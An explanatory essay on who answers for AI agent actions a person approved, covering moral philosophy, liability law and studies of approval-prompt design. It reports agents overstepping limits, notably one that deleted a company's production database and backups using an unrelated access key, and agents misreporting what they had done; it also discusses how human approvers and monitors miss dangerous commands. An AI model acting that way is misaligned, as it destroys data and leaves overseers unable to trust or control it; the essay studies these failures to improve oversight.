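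Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the students' average measured share correlated at 0.98 with the predictions and at 0.94 with how much they felt they had contributed. People therefore seem to have a fair sense of how much they add. However, these correlations compare only six averages, and the students got feedback after every decision, which approvers rarely get. How much students felt they had contributed also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on their actual contribution. An approver who overrates an agent may therefore feel less responsible than their influence warrants.

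The questions about contribution measured how much students had relied on the system, not whether they would accept blame. Students also rated whether a human using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Those with low ability and an accurate system rated this at 4.3, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. Douer and Meyer put the two sets of ratings on a common scale and found similar patterns, but the raw scores suggest that people may hold someone responsible for a decision to which that person contributed little.

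*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes separate scores, for a single past event, for how much of the information came from the human and how reasonable the human's choice was. In the paper's example, a system warns of a problem. The warning alone would make a problem 72% likely, but the person's own observation points strongly the other way, and the two together imply a probability of only 8%. The person ignores the warning, and the problem turns out to be real. They supplied 79% of the information behind the decision, but the decision was entirely reasonable and they were unlucky.

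By these scores, an engineer who relied on the agent's description supplied almost none of the information. Whether approving was reasonable depends on what the engineer knew at the time. The main complaint against the engineer is that they should have found out more before approving, which the scores don't measure.

### Does an uninformed click count?

One argument for excusing the engineer is that approving an action makes a person answerable for it only if they understand what they are approving. The engineer thought they were approving the deletion of old test orders, and never agreed to delete customers' orders. By this argument, all responsibility for deleting the customers' orders stays with the people who built the agent and gave it access to the database.

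The usual reply is that the engineer had accepted the job of checking. Ignorance excuses people only when they are not to blame for being ignorant. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that what they do next is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who fails to read a clear sign warning that the button below it starts the treadmill. An approver who approves an action without reading the prompt has done much the same thing and is negligent.

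The strength of this reply depends on what is written on the sign. In the "make clean" example, the instruction to delete the source code was in a file that the prompt didn't show, so someone who read the whole prompt would have known no more about the deletion than someone who skipped it. The engineer's prompt showed the address but didn't mark it as live, so the engineer had to read the address and then look it up. That takes more effort than reading a sign, but it isn't much to ask before a deletion.

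A second difficulty is that the engineer may not have realised they were being careless. Some philosophers argue that people are to blame for their ignorance only if they knowingly did something wrong that led to it. On this view, an engineer who thought "this might be production, but I'm late" would be to blame, but one who clicked out of habit would be to blame only if they had knowingly let the habit form. Many people never make such a choice, so this view would excuse most everyday carelessness.

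Rudy's *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* rejects that view for relying on too narrow an idea of control, and argues instead that people can be to blame for failing to notice something they had the capacity to notice. This seems closer to how people judge the forgetful babysitter. It also gives some weight to habituation. If an ordinary person could no longer take in the fiftieth prompt of the day, the engineer lacked the capacity too, and whoever arranged for 50 prompts a day bears more responsibility.

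Both the argument and the reply are too simple if they treat responsibility as something one party hands to another. The engineer's failure to check doesn't make the company's handling of its production credentials any less careless. In this example, the engineer deserves some blame for skipping an easy lookup, but the company probably deserves more because it could have prevented the loss without relying on anyone's attention.

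### When could an approver have done the job?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, connect what an overseer deserves with whether their oversight can work. They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Did the engineer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to affect the system or its results | Yes, refusing would have stopped the deletion |
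| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and how to avert it | Only partly, since nothing marked the address as live |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action, carry it out and stay attentive | Probably, unless a long run of prompts had worn down their attention |
| Fitting intentions | A genuine aim of reducing risk | Partly, since they also wanted the task finished |

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. Sterz and colleagues sum up the relationship as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Several people can meet the conditions at once and so share responsibility.

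If this is right, a company can't make someone deserve blame for missing a harmful action they had no real chance of catching. A prompt that gives the approver too little information neither prevents harm nor makes the approver responsible for it.

Approvers have causal power only if their choices can make a difference. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to do so, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work. Faas's drone overseers faced pseudo-options, and felt less responsible when they had only one action to accept or reject. An unattractive option is still a real one, so the engineer had a real option to say no, even if it meant missing a deadline.

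The condition of fitting intentions explains how someone can be responsible and still be a poor overseer. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruitment manager who has to prevent unfairness in hiring but also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who seem less suitable. The engineer had a similar conflict between finishing the task and checking it. That conflict may make the engineer a worse overseer without reducing the responsibility they deserve for a missed check.

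Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as *having* sufficient knowledge of the situation, which leaves a loophole. An engineer who never reads prompts lacks that knowledge, so under this definition they aren't responsible for what they approve, while an engineer who reads every prompt is. The definition works better if it also includes knowledge the person could easily get, which brings back the question of what they ought to have known.

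Public opinion doesn't follow this account closely. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes an experiment in which 520 people read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, and the patient died. In some versions, the system was properly under human control, meaning that it responded to the reasons people would consider decisive and at least one person understood how it worked. When the system was not under proper control, participants blamed the IT staff and the hospital's board more, but they blamed the nurse who operated it just as much. If the poor design made the error harder for the nurse to catch, they should have blamed the nurse less.

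### Is there ever nobody to blame?

A responsibility gap occurs when no human has the control and knowledge needed to be responsible. Matthias and the philosopher Robert Sparrow think that unpredictable machines create such gaps. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, even the firmest defenders of this view accept that gaps depend on the context and that meaningful human control can prevent them.

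Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. A reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and a negligent one fails to take reasonable care. Under either standard, a person can be responsible without predicting exactly what a machine will do. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI creates a gap. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility.

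For approved actions, negligence and recklessness seem to cover most cases. Developers and companies could foresee this kind of mistake, because Anthropic's log of agent misbehaviour already included attempts to change production databases. That is enough to expect them to take precautions, even though no one could have predicted that this agent would choose this address on this day.

A gap is more plausible when several people each rely on a safeguard that usually works. Suppose an automated reviewer has a good record, the engineer checks the address against a list that is wrong through nobody's fault, and the company has followed accepted practice. A harmful command could still get through even though nobody was careless. But somebody decided to use the agent knowing that a few such commands would get through. If that risk was reasonable, nobody may deserve blame for the lost order, but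 the person who accepted it still owes the customer more of an explanation than the engineer who clicked "approve" does.

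## Who is legally liable for an action that a person approved?

Somebody may have to pay for the lost order even if nobody deserves blame for it. The law has no single rule for people who approve something without knowing what it involves. In agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, approving what someone has already done usually binds the approver only if they knew the important facts. In contract law, clicking to accept terms can bind a person who hasn't read them.

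### Two rules about not knowing

The agency-law rule on later approval is called ratification. Suppose an employee who has no authority to buy vans orders one in the company's name, and a director later accepts the purchase. The company must then pay as if it had authorised the order beforehand. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, which defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another".

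The director must have known what the employee bought, though. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of all relevant events. Under the California Civil Code's *Section 2314*, people can take back a ratification they made with "imperfect knowledge of the material facts".

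Ignorance is a weaker excuse for someone who had reason to investigate. The American Law Institute's page describes a case about illegal advertising text messages, in which one defendant had an agency relationship with the sender. The court held that the sender's acts did not bind this defendant because it didn't know of the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. An unfamiliar address in a deletion command might give a reasonable approver cause to check further.

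Ratification applies only loosely to approval prompts. It concerns acts that have already happened, but the engineer approved the deletion beforehand, which is closer to giving authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) also defines an agent as a person, and software isn't one. A court could apply the principle by analogy but wouldn't have to.

Another rule in the Restatement covers consent given before the act. A principal (the person an agent acts for) can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach a human agent's duty of loyalty, but only if the agent discloses every material fact that the agent knows or should know. The consent must also cover either a specific act or a type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the work. By that standard, an approval request with "Remove stale test orders" above an unlabelled production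 address is poor disclosure. A "don't ask again" answer given for a harmless query would be doubtful consent to a mass deletion.

Contract law is harsher. Suppose a purchasing agent shows the prompt "Reorder gloves" with a quantity of 5,000 boxes, and the buyer approves it, thinking it says the usual 500. The supplier sees an ordinary order and ships the gloves. The buyer's company probably has to pay if the screen showed the quantity clearly enough.

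The two rules differ because they protect different people. The supplier relied on the order and couldn't have known that nobody read it. When a director ratifies a purchase, the employee has already acted, and it would be unfair to hold the company to facts that the employee kept back. The customer who needed insulin needles didn't rely on the engineer's click, so their claim depends on whether somebody broke a contract with them or carelessly harmed them.

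### How a confirmation screen removes a defence

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act's official commentary treats an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, as a tool of whoever uses it. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A company therefore can't escape a purchase by showing that no one was asked to approve it.

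The Act lets individuals undo some errors they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. For example, under the West Virginia Legislature's version, *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website can cancel if the website gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must also tell the shop promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them.

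According to the commentary, shoppers lose this right if a confirmation screen shows them everything they entered and asks them to accept it again. They lose it even if they don't read the screen. They may still be able to rely on the general law of mistake, but that is usually harder.

The rule is hard to apply to AI agents. If the buyer's own agent picks the wrong quantity, no individual has made the error, and the commentary leaves errors by electronic agents to other rules. If the buyer then approves that quantity, the buyer has made an error too, but in response to a prompt from the buyer's software, not the seller's. Read literally, the rule might still let the buyer cancel unless the seller's system also offered a chance to correct the order. If an AI agent clicks through the seller's confirmation page before any human sees it, the 1999 text doesn't settle whether the buyer had an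 opportunity to fix the mistake.

Under the Act, a standing order placed online can be a binding contract. Deleting the company's record of that contract doesn't cancel it. The Act doesn't govern the deletion itself, because it covers dealings between people, and an engineer who tidies the company's own database isn't dealing with another person.

### What users sign, and what they sign with

The law firm Proskauer expects that people who get used to an agent may approve purchases without vetting them and then try to pass the cost on to its developer. Contracts usually make this difficult. The firm found that the terms for early AI agent devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and asked users to cover the provider's losses if someone else sued (an indemnity).

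The large developers' terms have a similar effect. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms made users responsible for the actions its services took in response to their inputs. Under OpenAI's terms, users were to check output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate, and the company's liability was capped at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Users accept the risk when they agree to these terms, whether or not they later approve a particular action, so an approval prompt changes very little under the contract.

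Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms when they are hidden or grossly unfair. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, and the customer never accepted the developer's terms.

In payments, companies are turning approval into formal evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, centers on the "mandate", a record that the user signs cryptographically. When users are present, they approve each purchase by signing a cart mandate for particular goods at a particular price. When they will be away, they sign an intent mandate beforehand, which works like a standing rule with conditions such as a maximum price.

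A signed cart helps a merchant show that the user authorised the purchase. It also protects the user, because a charge that doesn't match the cart is easy to spot. But the signature shows only that someone used the right key to approve certain data, not that they understood what they approved. In the glove example, it would prove the order for 5,000 boxes but wouldn't make the buyer's mistake any easier to prove.

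### Three possible kinds of carelessness

Without a contract, the customer could sue for negligence. They would have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a kind of harm for which the law gives compensation. American judges sometimes test reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Failing to take a precaution is careless if:

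*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. If there was a 1% risk of eight hours of repairs, the engineer fails this test, because the lookup would have taken 30 seconds and the expected loss was about five minutes.

The company could have kept production credentials out of a file that an agent doing test work could read. Suppose this precaution would have cost $200 in staff time, and an accident would cause a loss of $20,000, including a customer's hospital stay. The company was careless if the chance of such an accident was above 1%. The chance could easily be higher than that at a company that gives agents to many engineers for a year.

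Even if only the engineer was careless, the company would probably pay. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. This rule doesn't cover the AI agent, which is neither a person nor an employee. The engineer's approval therefore helps the customer's claim, because it is an identifiable act by an identifiable employee. If an automated reviewer had allowed the command instead, the customer would have to argue that the company carelessly set up or supervised the system.

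A claim against the developer is harder. The customer could argue that the prompt should have marked the address as live, and the developer would reply that the engineer's approval was the real cause. In general, a foreseeable careless act doesn't excuse an earlier one, and developers would struggle to argue that they couldn't foresee careless approval. When promoting automated review, Anthropic reported that testers approved 86% of planted dangerous commands. Customers could use such data as evidence against a developer's own manual prompts.

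Liability also depends on the kind of loss. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties with no contract. If the customer only had to buy needles elsewhere at a higher price, a negligence claim against the developer would probably fail. The claim would have a better chance if the customer became ill.

### "The AI did it" is not a defence in California

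The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that courts might struggle with AI systems that can behave in ways nobody foresaw, because traditional liability depends on foreseeable harm and blameworthy conduct. A Canadian tribunal had rejected a related argument in 2024, when Air Canada suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

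The Californian law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and they can present evidence, such as an approval log, that somebody else was at fault. The medical supply company can't blame the agent's autonomy, but it can blame the developer's uninformative prompt. The developer can respond that the engineer chose "accept".

Suppose a jury values the customer's injury at $20,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 30% to the developer and 10% to the engineer. The company is liable for its employee's share, so it pays $14,000 and the developer pays $6,000 (leaving aside rules that may let the customer collect more from one of them first). If the log persuades the jury to move another 20 points of fault from the developer to the engineer, the company's share rises to $18,000 and the developer's falls to $2,000, while the engineer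 probably still pays nothing. In a workplace, the approval mainly changes how the two businesses split the damages.

### Who "accessed" Amazon?

The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on a related question in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A lower court barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first appeals ruling on how the federal law applies to AI agents.

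The judges held that "it was the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", with the agent's help. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that much depended on the technical set-up. The agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

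The ruling treated the access as the users' own because they had given the assistant a task, and it did not depend on whether they approved each click. If other courts reason the same way, an agent's acts would still be the user's even if approval prompts were removed. This also puts users at risk, since somebody who "accesses" a computer without permission may break the law. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the decision and quoted the court's worry that Amazon's approach could "expose users themselves to criminal liability".

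The decision covers only the two hacking laws, so it does not establish a general rule that users are liable for what their agents do. It leaves open claims for breach of contract or negligence. The judges also said that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website's servers directly. They ruled on a temporary order, not the final outcome, and Amazon asked the full court on August 18 to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026).

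### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU is about to make claims against developers easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product, and a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The directive (Council of the EU, 2024) requires member states to have national rules in place by December 9, 2026.

Many EU countries will be late in turning the directive into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve other countries had drafts (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). The German parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). These delays matter to victims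 because they generally can't sue a private company under a directive until their country has made it national law.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8, and the 1985 directive still covers older products. Developers often update AI agents, so courts may have to decide when an updated agent counts as a new product.

Only a natural person can claim, and only for certain losses, including death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data "not used for professional purposes". Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, points out to German consumers that data loss is covered. Someone whose agent wiped their family photos could claim, but the medical supply company couldn't claim for its database. The customer couldn't claim merely because a parcel didn't come, but could if they became ill without the needles.

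Claimants would have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider a product's presentation, its technical features and its "reasonably foreseeable use". Approving a prompt without reading it is arguably a foreseeable use. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider its failure to do so, which could matter for an automated reviewer sold as a safety feature.

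The directive also makes it easier for the customer to prove a claim. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

The effect of an approval depends on who gave it. If a third party's act helped cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. The engineer is a third party, so their approval wouldn't reduce what the developer owes the customer, though the developer might later recover some of the money from the company under national law. But if the victim's own fault contributed to the harm, a court can reduce or refuse compensation. A consumer who approves the deletion of their own photos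 may therefore receive less compensation, or none.

Developers can't avoid this liability to victims through their terms of service. A company that builds an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A company can count as one too if it substantially modifies another developer's agent outside that developer's control and then uses it. Free, open-source software developed or supplied outside business activity is exempt.

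Product liability doesn't replace ordinary negligence law, which each country still sets for itself. The European Commission proposed common rules to make fault by AI developers and users easier to prove, but withdrew them in 2025.

### When the human has to be real

Some European rules require a human decision-maker who has real influence over the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A bank might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve" on every loan refusal that an agent drafts.

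A bank probably couldn't avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve each refusal. Guidance that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018 requires meaningful oversight, "rather than just a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If the employee has approved 10,000 refusals and changed none, the bank will struggle to show that the oversight was meaningful. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, based on whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

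The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA had made no formal decision and the bank couldn't explain the score.

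The case concerned a company that supplies scores, but the reasoning also applies to an agent whose proposals employees nearly always accept, because the court looked at what determined the outcome rather than who formally announced it. If the rule applies, the bank needs a legal ground for automating the decision, such as the applicant's explicit consent. It normally also has to let the applicant contest the result and have a human intervene, so a bank that used a sham approver might have to provide a real one.

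The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or to assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and stop or override them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties would rule out many of the approval prompts described so far, but the EU has postponed them until December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

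An agent that tidies a database probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. For systems that are, the Act could later strengthen product liability claims. Under the new directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. A victim might then use an unreadable approval prompt to prove a defect, whereas today a developer might use the approval as a defence.

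### The driver who watched and the driver who need not

An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Uber quickly settled with members of her family, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged the car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had looked down at a work device. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

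Federal safety investigators had named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch automation that usually works. Uber paid the family, and the driver got a criminal record. The case is the clearest legal example of a moral crumple zone, even though she had failed at her job.

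Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, someone who sits in the driver's seat while an authorised system drives is a "user-in-charge" and doesn't commit an offence because of how the car drives. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to regulators for the driving. The user remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and loses the immunity if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so within a set period. The government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

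Britain treats the user-in-charge more leniently at least partly because the role doesn't involve monitoring the road. A car qualifies for authorisation only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. Vasquez, by contrast, was in a test car whose safety depended on her attention.

Most approvers are in a position closer to Vasquez's, because the prompt exists to let them catch errors. But the British scheme suggests a principle that lawmakers could apply to agents. A developer could either show that its agent is safe without human checks and take responsibility for its actions, or keep the human check and give people a clear warning and enough time to respond. Currently, a developer can call its product safe because a person approves each action, and also point to that approval when something goes wrong.

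### Who would pay for the deleted orders?

The medical supply company would almost certainly pay first, and the customer might never need to mention AI. The company agreed to send needles and didn't. In American and English law, a seller who breaks a contract is normally liable even if it took care, so the company's liability wouldn't depend on who approved what.

| Loss | Most promising claim | Who probably pays |
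|---|---|---|
| The customer buys needles elsewhere at a higher price | Broken contract | The company |
| The customer becomes ill | Broken contract or negligence; in the EU, possibly product liability | The company, perhaps with the developer |
| The company spends days restoring its database | Contract with the developer | The company, because of the liability cap |

The claim for illness is the least certain. The company could argue that a person with diabetes would normally notice a missing parcel and buy needles from a pharmacy. A court might reduce the compensation or find that the deletion didn't cause the illness. A developer facing a product liability claim would make the same argument, and could add that it couldn't have foreseen that a database command would interrupt someone's medical supplies.

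In the EU, the customer could also try a claim under data protection law. The accidental destruction of personal data is a data breach, and people can claim compensation for harm if a company broke its duty to keep their data secure. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the EU's highest court held that a company can't prove this just by showing that someone under its authority ignored instructions. It would therefore be no defence that the company's engineer approved the action or should have read the prompt.

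The engineer would probably pay nothing. The customer could sue them for negligence, but would have more reason to sue the company, which has more money and is liable for its employees' negligence. The engineer's risk is that the company could use the log to discipline or dismiss them.

People without an employer to cover them are worse off. A freelance engineer who approved the same command might have to compensate the company under their contract, and could recover only a capped amount from the developer. A consumer who approves a bad purchase may have to pay for it.

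## Can approval be designed so that the approver is able to answer for it?

The engineer could lose their job over an approval prompt that made a good decision unlikely. Sterz and colleagues argue that people can answer for what they oversee if they have enough power, knowledge and attention. Better design could help with all three, but researchers have tested only a few of the proposed changes, mostly in small studies.

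### Asking less often

Wang and colleagues compared five types of safeguard and found none that gives strong protection for little effort. Of the 21 products they examined, 16 let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may touch, and 14 accept written rules. Boundaries reduce prompts, but they tend to loosen because people click "always allow" and no product has a systematic way to narrow permissions again. Many written rules are also weak, because products often give them to the model in ordinary language and rely on it to follow them.

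*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. The researchers first watched eight people use agents for jobs such as planning a trip or editing an image. When the final result was wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. A check partway through leaves less to search and redo, but it also takes time. The researchers' model estimates how likely an error is at each step and chooses the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time.

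One of their test tasks, filling an online shopping cart, had eight steps. Each had an 87.5% chance of going right and took 20 seconds to redo. The chance of an error in the first four steps is:

1 − 0.875⁴ = 41%

Finding that error after step four saves the 80 seconds the agent would otherwise spend on the last four steps. The expected saving is about 33 seconds, so a check at that point is worthwhile if it takes less than that.

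In the main study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent, sometimes with the model's checkpoints and sometimes with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% on tasks with an early error but increased it by 4.5% on tasks with a late one.

Zhou and colleagues did not give anyone a prompt at every step, so their result can't show that a coding agent could ask less often without causing more harm. The only downside their model counts is time, and each check comes after the steps it covers. For the medical supply company, a checkpoint just after the deletion would have come too late. Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

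### Showing what the action will do

Fewer prompts give people more time for each one, but this doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what they need to know. The invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the most direct test of better prompts, compared four versions, with 20 people using each.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
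| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full history in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, people who were told the consequence approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people shown only the plain history, with a plausible range from about 20 points less to 4 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

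In the invoice example, people saw a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The statement didn't call this a violation, so people had to compare it with the original instruction, which appeared on the same screen. They could also open the records behind the statement. The software built the statement from its own record of which files the agent had read and written, so the agent couldn't misdescribe what it had done.

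Using these prompts for every request would slow work and block legitimate actions. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Compared with the short description, the fullest prompt would stop about three more unsafe actions, block about 58 more legitimate ones and take nearly five extra hours. That could be worthwhile for deleting production data but not for running tests.

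The engineer would have needed a prompt such as "This will delete 2,300 orders from the database that served customers this morning." Software can generate that statement only if the company has recorded which databases are live. A wrong statement could be worse than none, since people may trust it without checking. Hossain and colleagues want a further study in which some of the statements are deliberately wrong.

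The approval must also apply to the action that runs. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", in which the command a person approves differs from the one the software executes. Their system ties each approval to the exact details the person saw. Without that link, an "accept" in the log could be used to hold someone responsible for a command they never saw.

### Holding the agent to its plan

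Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people may examine plans more closely than single commands. But after a plan is approved, the agent may do something else. The most common error in the pilot by Zhou and colleagues was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it had done. In one case the agent's list of steps gave a trip's start date as July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

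The agent that wiped PocketOS's database departed much further from its task. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) recounts that it was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and it found the access key it needed in an unrelated file. Someone who had approved a plan for the routine job would not have agreed to deleting the volume or using that key.

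A plan gives better protection if software enforces it as a set of limits. If the engineer's plan named one database address, the software could stop any command aimed at another address and prompt for approval. Such limits are harder to set for less clearly defined tasks. Wang and colleagues report that one system for generating such rules automatically found only about 71% of the rules it needed.

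Comparing actions with the user's instruction seems to help catch violations. In a separate test without people, the monitor built by Hossain and colleagues caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps. Without the comparison, it caught 37.5%, and its false alarm rate rose from about 4% to 12.5%. So warning that an action is "sensitive" is a poor substitute for checking it against the user's request.

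When limits are enforced, the approver answers for the plan they read, and whoever built the enforcement answers for any departure from that plan it let through.

### Making mistakes cheap to undo

If the company could restore deleted orders with one command, the engineer's approval would matter much less. On the earlier assumptions, where one prompt in 2,000 is harmful and reading catches half of the harmful ones, reading a prompt saves 7.2 seconds on average when each miss costs eight hours. If restoring the data takes five minutes, the saving falls to:

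300 × 1/2,000 × 1/2 = 0.075 seconds

People don't need to read an approval prompt if doing so would save only a fraction of a second. The company could let the agent delete orders without approval if deleted orders were kept in a holding area for 30 days, and use prompts only for actions that couldn't be reversed.

The founder of PocketOS was still working to restore service thirty hours after the agent deleted the database and its backups. A backup makes an action reversible only if the agent can't delete it, so the company has to keep the key to it away from the agent.

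Some actions can't be undone whatever the company does, such as leaking a file that a stranger has since read. Even the deleted order can be put right only for a while. If staff notice the loss the next morning, they can restore the order before the parcel is due, but restoring it won't help if they first hear of the loss from a customer who has run out of needles. Somebody therefore has to watch for missing orders, and it would be unreasonable to expect that of the person who clicked "approve" on a cleanup.

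### Making people stop and think

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies for inattentive approval and propose combining them. They do not test the remedies on people who approve agents' actions.

Several of the ideas deliberately add friction. An approver might write down their own view before seeing the agent's, choose when to see the agent's suggestion, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The first idea fits the case of the deleted orders particularly well. If the engineer had entered the test database's address before starting, they could have noticed that the command contained a different one or, better still, software could have compared the two.

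Asking for a reason is less promising if it happens often. People who click without reading can also type "cleanup" without thinking, which would make the approval look more considered in the log than it was. Security warnings that changed their appearance kept people's attention, which gives some support for varying the prompt, but a change in appearance won't help anyone recognise a production address. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance.

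Employers could also plant known errors to see whether approvers catch them, as Anthropic did with its testers. Someone who misses one might get a break or more training. Planting errors has better support than most of the list, because short bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only remedy that worked in Wolfe's search experiments. It also makes attention tests part of the job, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results for workplace surveillance.

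Breaks and rotation address fatigue, but they may help only to a limited extent if Anthropic's test is typical, because testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. An approver who can't interpret a command is a poor safeguard even when rested. Regular practice at doing the task without an agent is meant to address that, but it takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

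### Giving the decision to someone else

The engineer had a reason to approve the action because he or she wanted the database tidied. Mitchell and colleagues propose that the approver be someone who does not benefit from the action. A database administrator would have less interest in finishing the engineer's task and would be more likely to recognise the address. Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

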